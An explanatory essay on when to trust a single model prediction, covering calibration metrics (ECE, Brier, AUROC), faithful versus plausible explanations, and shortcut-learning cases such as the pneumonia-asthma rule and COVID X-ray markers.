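# Trusting a Single Model Prediction: The Limits of Calibration and the Explanations People Can Use

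## What it means to trust a single prediction

A predictive model is a computer program that takes a description of a case and predicts something its user does not know, such as whether a patient has a disease, a borrower will repay, or a student will drop out. Many models also return a number between 0 and 1, the probability that the answer is correct. Engineers usually judge a model by its results over thousands of cases, but its users often see one answer at a time and must decide whether to act on it. Calibration researchers study whether the probabilities match how often the answers are right. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) look for ways to show why a model gave its answer.

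A surgeon has a patient who may have a disease that only an operation can cure. Given the patient's scan, blood results and history, a model predicts "disease" with probability 0.8. The surgeon must decide whether to operate. If the patient has the disease, it will progress while she waits, but operating on a healthy patient would expose them to the risks of anaesthesia, bleeding and infection for no benefit.

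### Where the 0.8 comes from

The builders of such a model start with records of past patients whose diagnosis doctors already know. Each record holds predictors, or features, such as age or the pixel values of a scan, together with the outcome. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs for these patients come close to the recorded outcomes. A model with many parameters can overfit, which means it fits the training patients so closely that it also fits chance patterns that will not recur in other patients. Builders can detect overfitting by holding some patients back from training and measuring performance only on them. *Methodological guidance on clinical prediction models in mental health research* warns that testing on patients already used in training gives drastically over-optimistic results, and its literature search found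 models whose papers mentioned no separate test group.

Builders measure more than a model's accuracy on the held-out patients. *Developing clinical prediction models*, a guide for medical researchers, distinguishes discrimination, which is how well a model separates patients into groups at different risk, from calibration, which is how closely its predictions match observed outcomes. A model can have one without the other. If it gives every sick patient a risk of 0.9 and every healthy patient 0.7, it separates the two groups perfectly, but its predictions for the healthy patients are much too high.

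How a model arrives at 0.8 depends on what kind of model it is. A neural network that sorts cases into classes, a classifier, ends its computation with one raw score per class. A formula called softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the raw score for class i, and the sum runs over all the classes. If "disease" scores 1.39 and "no disease" scores 0, the exponentials are about 4 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives 0.8 and 0.2. The results are always positive and add up to one, even for an untrained network with random parameters, so only a comparison with real outcomes can provide evidence that the disease turns up in 80 of 100 such patients.

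There are several ways to get a confidence score from a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. The simplest is to ask for a number in the prompt. A user can also run the same question several times and count how often the answer comes back. A third way is to use the probabilities of the tokens, or small pieces of text, that make up the answer. The model produces text token by token, and at each step softmax assigns a probability to every possible next token. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) points out that some of the most widely used commercial services do not return token probabilities, so this third method is often unavailable.

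A model's measured confidence depends a good deal on the method used to measure it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open language models on four question-answering datasets, keeping each answer fixed and changing only the text before it. Average token confidence was 0.15 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.73 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. The confidences that models state, by contrast, bunch together. On a standard collection of film-review sentences, Merdjanovska and colleagues got only eight distinct values from Qwen3-32B, and more than half of its stated confidences were exactly 95%.

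A model's stated confidence does seem to reflect some evaluation of its answer, though it may still be wrong about a given patient. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied activations, the numbers a neural network computes between input and output, in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They copied activations from just after a low-confidence answer into the same position after a high-confidence one. The stated confidence fell, although the question and the answer had not changed. The activations at that position also accounted for variation in stated confidence that token probabilities did not.

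### Trusting a model and trusting its answer

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) distinguishes trusting a model, which means expecting it to behave reasonably once it is in use, from trusting a prediction, which means being willing to act on it. A hospital committee choosing software has to decide whether to trust the model. A surgeon may accept the committee's decision and still not know whether to act on the model's prediction for her patient.

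In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) describe a model that does no better than coin flips overall but whose errors follow a pattern. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the model is right for 90% of patients under fifty and 10% of those over fifty, and the two groups are equally large. Its overall accuracy is 50%, yet a surgeon who knows the pattern has good reason to act on its answer for a patient of thirty. Conversely, a model with 95% accuracy may fail on the kind of patient now waiting for surgery. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues conclude that trusting a model to be correct depends less on its general performance than on whether the user can tell which cases it gets right.

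### Attitude, act and warrant

People also use the word "trust" for both what they feel and what they do. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, a widely used review, define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, which here means following the model's answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction, defining trust as a willingness to be vulnerable and reliance as acting on advice.

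Lee and See separated trust from behavior because much besides trust determines what people do. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on. Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that someone may also think little of a system but have to rely on it, like a surgeon on a night shift with no colleague to consult. Consistent with this, the correlation between people's reported trust and how often they followed a system's advice was 0.25 in an experiment by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, and 0.425 in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

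People can rely on automation too much or too little. Lee and See describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to step in. They also mention paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost any benefit the controllers might have brought.

People can also trust a model strongly without good reason. For Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, trust is warranted when the model's actual capability causes it. They propose testing this by measuring how much people trust the model, making the model worse or better, and measuring again. If their trust does not change, something else was causing it, perhaps a polished interface. By this standard, a surgeon who believes the 0.8 because the screen looks professional has unwarranted trust, even if the model is excellent and the patient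 happens to have the disease. A single decision needs a narrower standard, because a model can be capable in general but poor on patients like this one. For the surgeon's trust to be warranted in the sense that matters to her, it must rest on evidence that the system is reliable in this case.

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues see two sources of evidence for trusting a model. In their example, people may trust a doctor who cites respected studies for a diagnosis or one who has a long history of correct diagnoses. Trusting a track record means trusting the evaluation behind it, so the past cases have to resemble future ones. Trusting the reasoning requires more of the user, who must understand how the model really reached its answer and already have some idea of what good reasoning on the question looks like. A layperson can follow every branch of a small decision tree about a specialist matter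 and still not know whether to believe it. Much of the debate over explanation is about whether a good enough track record makes it unnecessary to understand the reasoning.

### Appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. In the surgeon's case, the model predicts disease. The surgeon can follow or override that prediction, and the prediction can be right or wrong, so there are four possible results.

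| | Surgeon follows the model and operates | Surgeon overrides the model and does not operate |
|---|---|---|
| **Model right:** the patient has the disease | Appropriate reliance: the operation treats a real disease | Under-reliance: the disease progresses |
| **Model wrong:** the patient does not have it | Over-reliance: a healthy person undergoes surgery | Appropriate reliance: a healthy person avoids surgery |

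Of the 22 experimental studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used this scheme. Another ten used a stricter one, in which participants give their own judgement before seeing the model's. These studies ask for the initial judgement because a surgeon who already suspected the disease before reading "disease" on the screen may not have relied on the model at all. Her agreement with the model would still count as appropriate reliance in the table.

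*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) raises a deeper difficulty, which is that nobody can fill in the table until the outcome is known. Two loan applications might be identical in every recorded detail and get the same recommendation from the model, yet one borrower repays and the other defaults. The table then counts following the advice as appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, though no lender could have told them apart. Fok and Weld would judge the strategy instead, so that reliance is appropriate when the model is more likely than the person to be right, given what the person knows at the time.

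This is surely the fairer way to judge a surgeon, but it depends entirely on what she knows at the time. If she knows only past accuracy, her best policy is to follow whichever has the better record, herself or the model, for every patient, so the two together can never do better than the better one alone. To improve on that, she needs information about the case in front of her, such as whether it is a kind the model tends to get wrong. Fok and Weld give the example of a camera with automatic exposure, which is usually accurate but errs on snowy landscapes. Experienced photographers leave it on most of the time and override it in the snow.

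### Why the single case matters

If the model is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 patients who receive a 0.8 have the disease. A hospital writing a general rule can weigh 80 useful operations against 20 needless ones and may reasonably decide that the benefit is worth the harm. The surgeon cannot average in this way. Her patient either has the disease or does not, she cannot undo the operation, and the benefit to the 80 does not help a patient who turns out to be one of the 20. Lee and See include vulnerability in their definition of trust, but here most of that vulnerability falls on the patient rather than on the surgeon who trusts the model. Grossi (2008), in *The single individual in medicine*, complains more generally that medical statistics describe groups although doctors have to treat individuals, and that an intervention that is effective for a population may not be effective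 for a given patient.

If a surgeon knows nothing about a patient beyond what went into the model, and has no better judgement of her own, the best guide available is how often the outcome occurs in the patient's group. When the stakes are low, people sensibly rely on that frequency alone; hardly anyone, for example, investigates why a film recommendation was wrong. Before an irreversible operation, it is worth some effort to find out whether anything about the patient makes the model's usual record a poor guide.

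### Faithful and plausible explanations

One way to judge a single prediction is to look at its basis. Ribeiro and colleagues define an explanation as text or an image that helps a person understand how the parts of an input relate to the model's prediction. In their example, a model predicts that a patient has flu. The explanation lists the patient's sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can compare this list with her own knowledge of the illness before deciding whether to accept the prediction.

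The comparison helps only if the list is true of the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that faithfulness must be kept separate from plausibility. A faithful explanation reports what actually led the model to its answer, while a plausible one sounds right to its reader, whether or not it is faithful. Suppose the surgeon's model reached 0.8 mainly because the scan came from a portable machine, which the hospital uses for its sickest patients. An explanation that said so would be faithful, and would alarm her. If it instead attributed the score to the dark mass on the left, it would be plausible but false as an account of the model, even if the mass is there.

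Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's real reasoning. They argue that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible result because of the legal consequences. The judge can't catch the error by reading carefully, because anyone who could see that an explanation misdescribes the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

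An explanation can improve people's decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because the highlighted punctuation would lead them to reject wrong answers, but the highlights would have no connection to how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation of a complex model can be perfectly faithful, because explanations simplify and so lose information. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is, for one input at a time if necessary. The surgeon has only one input. What does she need to know about it, beyond the 0.8, before she operates?

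## How a correct prediction can still be untrustworthy

A stopped clock shows the right time twice a day. Anyone who looks at it then will form a true belief, but only by luck, because the position of the hands doesn't depend on the time. The philosopher Bertrand Russell used this example to show that a true belief need not be knowledge. A working clock would show the same time at that moment, but it would also be right an hour later.

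A correct prediction is trustworthy when whatever made it correct would also have made it correct in relevantly similar cases. A correct prediction that fails this condition doesn't deserve trust. The outcome can't show whether a correct prediction meets the condition, because the outcome is the same either way.

Relevantly similar cases differ only in things that don't bear on the outcome. Suppose again that the surgeon's model gave 0.8 mainly because the scan came from a portable machine. The cases to compare are an equally sick patient scanned on a fixed machine and a healthy patient scanned on the portable one. If the model would get both wrong, it was right about the surgeon's patient by luck, even if relying on the machine type gives correct predictions for most patients at that hospital. Good models also fail on some similar cases, so trustworthiness in this sense is a matter of degree.

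Testing on held-out patients often fails to expose this kind of luck. Those patients usually come from the same source as the training patients, so the same accidental patterns appear in both groups. Three well-known cases show problems that an accuracy figure can hide.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a research project compared methods of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks did best. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted features. AUC measures discrimination, which is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to one who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.

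Another method in the project produced readable rules, and one was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. According to AAAS's abstract of a 2017 talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers took this rule to the doctors at their next meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but they thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

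The AUC did not reveal the problem because the test patients had received the same care as the training patients. "Low risk" was correct for an asthmatic patient because intensive care followed. If a hospital had acted on the prediction and sent the patient home, the patient would have missed the care that made the prediction correct.

The researchers knew several ways to repair the asthma fault in the neural networks, such as retraining them without that feature. They rejected the networks anyway because they could not tell what else needed repair. Perhaps pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, and the networks had learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same thing about asthma, but anyone could correct it by changing one weight. The researchers inferred that the neural networks had learned the asthma rule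 because the rule learner had found it in the same data. That seems a safe inference, though nobody found the rule inside a neural network.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to 14,199 of the project's patients with a model that adds up a risk score for each feature and for a few pairs of features, each of which can be graphed. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression at 0.843. The graphs showed the asthma pattern again, and also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk. The original project had missed these two patterns, so the worry about undiscovered faults seems to have been justified. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care.

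Whether such a model needs repair depends on its use. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says the unrepaired model is good for health insurers. An insurer wants to know who will die given the care hospitals normally provide, so the relevant comparison is with other asthmatic patients who go to intensive care. A doctor deciding whether to admit someone instead needs to know what would happen without that care.

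### Wolves in the snow

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to see whether people would notice. They used 20 photographs to train it to tell wolves from huskies, choosing them so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

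They then showed ten of the classifier's answers to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight answers were correct, but the classifier misidentified a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. Ten students trusted it to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned the snow or background as something it might be using. Next, the students saw the same photographs with explanations from LIME, a method that alters parts of an input to estimate how much each part affected the prediction. After seeing them, three students trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned the snow.

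The score of eight out of ten did not show that the correct answers depended on the scenery. The explanations probably helped the students see this, but no comparison group looked at the photographs twice without them, so a second look may account for some of the change. The fault was also easy to recognise once the explanation highlighted the snow, because everyone knows that snow is not part of a wolf. A doctor may not be certain whether a highlighted patch of lung is relevant.

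Ribeiro and colleagues also describe a fault that was not introduced deliberately. A classifier sorted messages from online discussion groups into those about Christianity and those about atheism, with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was 57.3%, not much better than guessing. A second version, trained without many of these accidental features, scored 88.6% on the held-out messages and 69.0% on the web pages, so choosing by held-out accuracy would have favored the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

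### X-rays and the marks of a hospital

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported models that could detect the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained models the same way to find out what such models learn (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020 preprint; published 2021). Their 408 X-rays of infected patients came from a public collection of images taken from scientific publications and websites, while the 112,120 X-rays of other patients came from a single American hospital. A model could therefore separate the infected from the uninfected using any consistent difference between the two sources, however trivial.

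The models did very well on held-out X-rays from these sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in and around Valencia, Spain. The researchers then used saliency maps, which highlight the regions of an image that contribute most to a model's output. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted arrows, the edges of the image, or the markers that label the patient's left or right side, whose style differed between the two sources.

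A highlighted region does not prove that the model relied on it, so DeGrave and colleagues tested this by swapping the side markers between an X-ray of an infected patient and one of an uninfected patient. Adding a marker typical of the infected group raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the opposite swap lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had a smaller effect.

The researchers also trained models on X-rays from the Valencia region alone, where both groups of patients came from similar sources. These models also did poorly on outside X-rays. Even good performance at a new hospital might not have shown that the models were detecting the disease, because some shortcuts work in many hospitals. Neural networks can predict a patient's sex from a chest X-ray. If the disease were more common in men everywhere, a model could use sex to gain accuracy at every hospital without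 detecting any sign of disease in the lungs. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19.

*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that such shortcuts are not limited to COVID-19 and that more data does not necessarily remove them. Better data may remove them. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes detectors for particular shortcuts, including differences in image sharpness and contrast. The detectors found both differences in one public collection of COVID-19 X-rays and neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. Such detectors can rule out only the shortcuts that someone has thought to look for.

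### Scoring the answer and the reasons separately

Many newer models write out reasons for their answers, which lets researchers grade the answer and the reasons separately. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* They asked four small models whether an image persuasively illustrated a message, such as "Make coffee at home", and compared the answers with human ratings. They counted the reasons as valid if the image supported the reasons and the reasons supported the answer. They then trained the models on reasons written by larger models and repeated the test. The table gives averages across the four models.

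| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, valid reasons | 33% | 59% |
| Right answer, invalid reasons | 23% | 15% |
| Wrong answer, valid reasons | 22% | 20% |
| Wrong answer, invalid reasons | 22% | 6% |

Before training, about two in five correct answers came with invalid reasons. Training reduced that share to about one in five, but it did not make valid reasons a good sign of a correct answer. In one trained model, 82% of right answers and 81% of wrong ones came with valid reasons, so checking the reasons would have barely helped a reader tell them apart.

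These percentages are approximate because another AI model judged whether the image supported the reasons. When it disagreed with human judges, it had usually rejected reasons they accepted, so the true share of invalid reasons is probably somewhat lower.

Models rewarded only for correct answers can still give bad reasons for them. In one set of results from models trained this way, 31 answers came with reasons that did not fit the image, and 27 of those answers were correct. One model described a first-aid kit as a gift box but still correctly judged that the picture was a poor illustration of "Prepare for national emergencies".

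In an example from *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a language model had to choose between two answers to a question about how long light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. One answer was about 6.62 hours, which is right, and the other was about five minutes, because of a mistake in converting units. The model produced two judgements, and both preferred the right answer. The first identified the conversion mistake. The second accepted "about 5 minutes" as factually correct and preferred the right answer mainly for its presentation. The first judgement scored 0.981 for the quality of its reasons, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the second scored 0.488. If the wrong answer had been better presented, the second judgement's reasons would have favoured it.

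Sun and colleagues also found evidence that better reasons help with new cases. They trained a model on pairs of judgements in which both verdicts were correct but one had better reasons. Adding these pairs to ordinary training on right and wrong verdicts raised accuracy from 46.7% to 52.9% on one independent test and from 39.1% to 42.6% on another. To count as correct, the model had to choose the better answer whichever order the two appeared in. Part of the gain may be due to the larger amount of training data.

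In medicine, too, models have given correct answers with bad reasons. *How Well Do Multimodal Models Reason on ECG Signals?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 often gave the correct diagnosis from a heart tracing while misdescribing the tracing itself. In 17% of the cases where a model's description failed the check, the cause was that the cardiologist's reference note mentioned something absent from the signal. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) reports cases in which models answered questions about medical images correctly but cited features the images did not contain.

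Omissions may be more common than false statements. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey, reports that for most leading models about 90% of reasoning steps agree with established medical knowledge, but completeness scores are only 70% to 80%. A model that leaves out important evidence can still get a straightforward case right if it notices the main symptom. The surgeon has more reason to worry when a patient's main symptom suggests the wrong diagnosis.

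None of these studies establishes that the written reasons produced the answers. A model might write poor reasons for an answer it reached by a sound method, or the reverse.

### The case for relying on tested accuracy

Some philosophers think that all this attention to reasons is misplaced, and that tested reliability is enough. Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A doctor who is deciding about a patient needs good grounds for thinking that the model's answer is correct.
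2. Evidence of reliability provides such grounds, even if nobody can follow the model's computation. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, call this view computational reliabilism. The evidence they have in mind includes validation, tests of robustness and a record of past successes and failures.
3. Medicine already accepts evidence of this kind. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades, and the reason it works is still uncertain.
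4. Explanations are often weaker evidence than test results. London notes that medical theories about causes are often incomplete or wrong. Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022), in *To explain or not to explain?*, add that an explanation of a complex model may misdescribe it for some inputs, and that doctors may mistake a correlation for a cause.
5. A doctor can therefore be justified in relying on a well-tested model without an explanation. Choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to explain would harm some patients.

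*Against Interpretability* (Krishnan, 2020) supports the conclusion with a different argument. People usually want to understand a model for some further purpose, such as checking that it is accurate or does not discriminate, and Krishnan argues that they can often achieve that purpose by other means.

The best evidence for this view is a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women. Gommers and colleagues reported the results in The Lancet in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* The trial randomly assigned women to have their scans read either by radiologists supported by AI or by two radiologists without it. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but this difference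 was not statistically significant. Interim results had also shown that AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, as the news site ecancer reported in January 2026.

The trial provides much stronger evidence than a high AUC on stored records because it compared what happened when hospitals used the system with what happened when they did not. None of the three historical models had passed such a test. A woman deciding whether to attend AI-supported screening has good reason to go, even if nobody can tell her how the model scores a scan.

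The Swedish trial matters partly because a good model does not always improve decisions. Amann and colleagues discuss software in Copenhagen that analyses emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher to a possible cardiac arrest. On past calls, it detected more arrests than the dispatchers did, and did so faster. But in a randomised trial, dispatchers with the software did not recognise a significantly larger share of arrests than those without it, because they rarely acted properly on the alerts. Amann and colleagues suggest that the dispatchers lacked trust, perhaps because many alerts were false alarms and the software did not show what had caused them. A reliabilist can accept this result and reply that hospitals should test the person and the model together, as the Swedish trial did.

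### A patient unlike those tested

A trial supports a policy for the population that took part, but it is weaker evidence about one scan, because detection can improve on average while getting worse for some cancers. Suppose, hypothetically, that AI support raised detection by 8 percentage points for 95% of cancers and lowered it by 18 points for the other 5%. The average gain would be 6.7 points, the same as in the Swedish trial. Durán and Jongsma themselves hold that a result's reliability is not enough to justify acting on it, and that doctors must also consider what is desirable for the patient.

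Suppose a woman comes to screening with scars from an operation that hardly any woman in the trial had undergone. A reliabilist can say that a method's reliability depends on the kind of case it is used on. If nobody has tested the system on women like her, its record gives her doctor little reason to trust its answer. The doctor should rely on the radiologists' own reading until someone has tested the system on such patients. Doctors are similarly cautious about giving children a drug tested only in adults. Software that flags unfamiliar inputs may help identify these patients. The reliabilist can add that an explanation would not solve the problem, because the method that produced it may also be unreliable on unusual scans.

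This answer is good but incomplete, because every patient differs from the tested patients in countless ways and the doctor has to know which differences matter. Some knowledge of a drug's mechanism often helps. If a drug leaves the body through the kidneys, for example, a doctor knows to be careful with a patient whose kidneys are failing. Few people would have thought to compare patients of the COVID-19 models by the style of the side marker on their X-rays. Researchers got the idea from the saliency maps, and the swapping experiment confirmed that the difference mattered. A reliabilist can welcome this, since a test still provided the decisive evidence, but the researchers had to examine the basis of the predictions to know what to test.

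When the pneumonia researchers wanted to run a trial, nobody had yet used their models on patients, so they had no record of successful use to rely on. They left out their most accurate models because they feared for the patients who would take part. The Swedish researchers could reduce this danger by testing AI as support for radiologists, who could overrule it.

A shortcut that works in every hospital poses a different problem, because a doctor combines the model's prediction with what she already knows. Suppose the use of a portable scanner is a sign of serious illness everywhere, and the surgeon's model relies on it. The surgeon already knows that her patient was too ill to be moved to the fixed scanner. If she treats the 0.8 as new evidence from the scan, she counts the same fact twice. A reliabilist may say that the shortcut does no harm, since the predictions are still usually right,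 and that is reasonable if the model decides alone.

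## What calibration guarantees and what it leaves out

The surgeon's model could rely on the type of scanner and still give accurate probabilities. If its scores are calibrated, 80% of the patients who receive 0.8 have the disease, whatever information the model used. For anyone who thinks tested accuracy is enough, calibration is valuable because it turns a general record of success into a probability that a doctor can use in a decision.

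### Definition and measurement

Let X stand for everything the model receives about a patient, s(X) for the score it gives, and Y for the outcome, which is 1 if the patient is ill and 0 if not. The model is perfectly calibrated if, for every score r that it gives,

P(Y = 1 | s(X) = r) = r

The left side is the share of patients scoring r who are ill. This share is calculated for a particular population, such as everyone who comes to one hospital with certain symptoms, so a model may be calibrated at that hospital and not at another. For models that choose among many possible answers, researchers use a second version of the definition, in which a share p of the answers given with confidence p are correct.

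Nobody can check either version exactly. As Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain, a score can take any value between 0 and 1, and a finite set of records cannot cover them all. A hospital may have only one patient with a score of 0.8137, and that patient is either ill or not. Researchers therefore sort cases with similar scores into bins, for example ten bins of width 0.1, and compare the average score in each bin with what happened. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps:

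ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of cases in bin m, n is the total number of cases, conf is the average score in the bin, and acc is the share of its patients who are ill (or, in the second version, the share of its answers that are correct). Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients score between 0.7 and 0.8, their average score is 0.76, and 60 of them are ill. The gap between 0.76 and 0.60 is 0.16, and the bin holds a tenth of the patients, so the bin adds 0.016 to the ECE. A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of zero.

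Because of this weighting, the ECE can be low even when the model makes large errors about rare patients. A bin that holds ten of the 1,000 patients can add at most 0.01 to the ECE, even if every score in it is badly wrong. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues describe an alternative, the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin.

Guo and colleagues' paper is best known for showing that neural networks had become overconfident as they improved. On a standard collection of small photographs, the average confidence of a five-layer network from 1998 closely matched its accuracy. A 110-layer network from 2016 was more accurate, but its confidence was substantially higher than its accuracy. Guo and colleagues suggest this happens because, once a network classifies almost all its training examples correctly, training can still reduce the loss (the measure of error it minimizes)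 by pushing the probabilities closer to 1, and large networks have plenty of capacity for this. In one training run, the error rate on test photographs fell from 29% to 27% while the predicted probabilities got worse.

The remedy they recommended, temperature scaling, divides all the raw scores by a single number T before softmax turns them into probabilities. Engineers choose the T that makes the probabilities best fit a set of held-out cases. In the surgeon's case the raw scores were 1.39 for "disease" and 0 for "no disease", so a T of 2 would reduce the 0.8 to 0.67. The answer with the highest score stays the same, so the method cannot reduce accuracy, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes. With only two classes, the ranking of patients by risk also stays the same. Temperature scaling can therefore correct the 0.8 without adding any information about who is ill.

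### Two calibrated models

Calibrated models can differ greatly in how useful they are. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients are ill. Model A gives every patient a score of 0.2. Model B gives 0.8 to 200 patients, of whom 160 are ill, and 0.05 to the other 800, of whom 40 are ill. Both are perfectly calibrated, because the share of patients who are ill at each score equals that score.

| | Model A | Model B |
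|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.07 |

The AUC in the pneumonia study is the AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of ill patients who score above each possible cut-off against the share of healthy patients who do. The area under it equals the chance that a random ill patient scores higher than a random healthy one, with ties counting as half. Under Model A, every pair of ill and healthy patients is tied, so the AUROC is 0.5. Under Model B, the ill patient scores higher in 76% of pairs and ties in 23%, so the AUROC is 0.76 + 0.115 = 0.875.

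AUROC measures discrimination alone, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If Model B gave 0.99 and 0.98 instead of 0.8 and 0.05, its AUROC would still be 0.875, but its scores would be useless as probabilities.

The Brier score is sensitive to both properties. It is the average squared difference between the score pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ:

Brier = (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Under Model A, each of the 200 ill patients contributes 0.8² = 0.64 and each of the 800 healthy ones 0.2² = 0.04, for an average of 0.16. The same calculation for Model B gives 0.07. Lower is better, and a little algebra shows why Model B does better. If a model gives the score p to a group in which a share q are ill, the group's average squared error is

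q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The second term is the penalty for poor calibration, and it is zero when p equals q. The first term shrinks as q approaches 0 or 1, so a model can reduce it only by sorting patients into groups that are mostly ill or mostly healthy, as Model B does but Model A does not.

The formula also shows that a model gets its best expected Brier score by giving the true frequency. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule. The Brier score is strictly proper, because every other answer does worse. ECE is not strictly proper, because a model that gives everyone the overall average can also get a perfect score. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this in a simulation of questions that varied in difficulty. A confidence measure that always gave 0.5, the average success rate, had an ECE of 0.00 but an AUROC of 0.50.

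### The case for acting on a calibrated score

The best argument for calibration is that it allows a doctor to combine a score with the harms at stake. Let c_FP be the harm of operating on a healthy patient, a false positive, and c_FN the harm of failing to operate on an ill one, a false negative. Both are relative to making the right choice for that patient. Among patients with a calibrated score p, a share 1 − p are healthy, so operating on all of them causes an average harm of (1 − p) × c_FP. Operating on none of them causes an average harm of p × c_FN. Operating is therefore better when

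p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If a needless operation and a missed disease are equally harmful, the threshold for operating is 0.5, and the surgeon operates at a predicted disease probability of 0.8. If a needless operation is nine times as harmful as a missed disease, the threshold rises to 0.9 and she waits. If a missed disease is nine times as harmful, the threshold falls to 0.1.

No other policy that uses the score alone causes less harm on average than the threshold rule, because such a policy cannot distinguish between patients with the same score, and the rule picks the less harmful option at every score. Applying the rule requires no explanation of the model or theory of the disease. The rule also keeps the medical facts separate from the values, so two patients with the same score can reasonably choose differently if one dreads surgery more than the other.

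This argument depends on calibration. Suppose only 40 of every 100 patients who receive a prediction of 0.8 are ill. If a needless operation does as much harm as failing to operate on an ill patient, a surgeon who followed the rule would operate on all 100 and harm 60, while waiting would harm only 40.

Discrimination determines how much good the rule can do. If the two errors are equally harmful, Model A's 0.2 never reaches the threshold, so the surgeon operates on nobody and 200 ill patients go untreated. Under Model B she operates on 200 patients, 40 of them healthy, and misses 40 ill ones, for 80 errors in all. If a missed disease is nine times as harmful as a needless operation, the surgeon using Model A operates on everyone, including 800 healthy patients. Model B's 40 needless operations and 40 missed diseases together do as much harm as 400 needless operations. In both situations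 the surgeon makes the best possible use of the score she has, but Model B's score is much more useful.

### A good average and no more

If a model is calibrated, then over many patients with a score of 0.8, about 80% will have the predicted outcome. But the surgeon gets no reason specific to the patient in front of her, and patients who share his score may differ widely in their actual risk.

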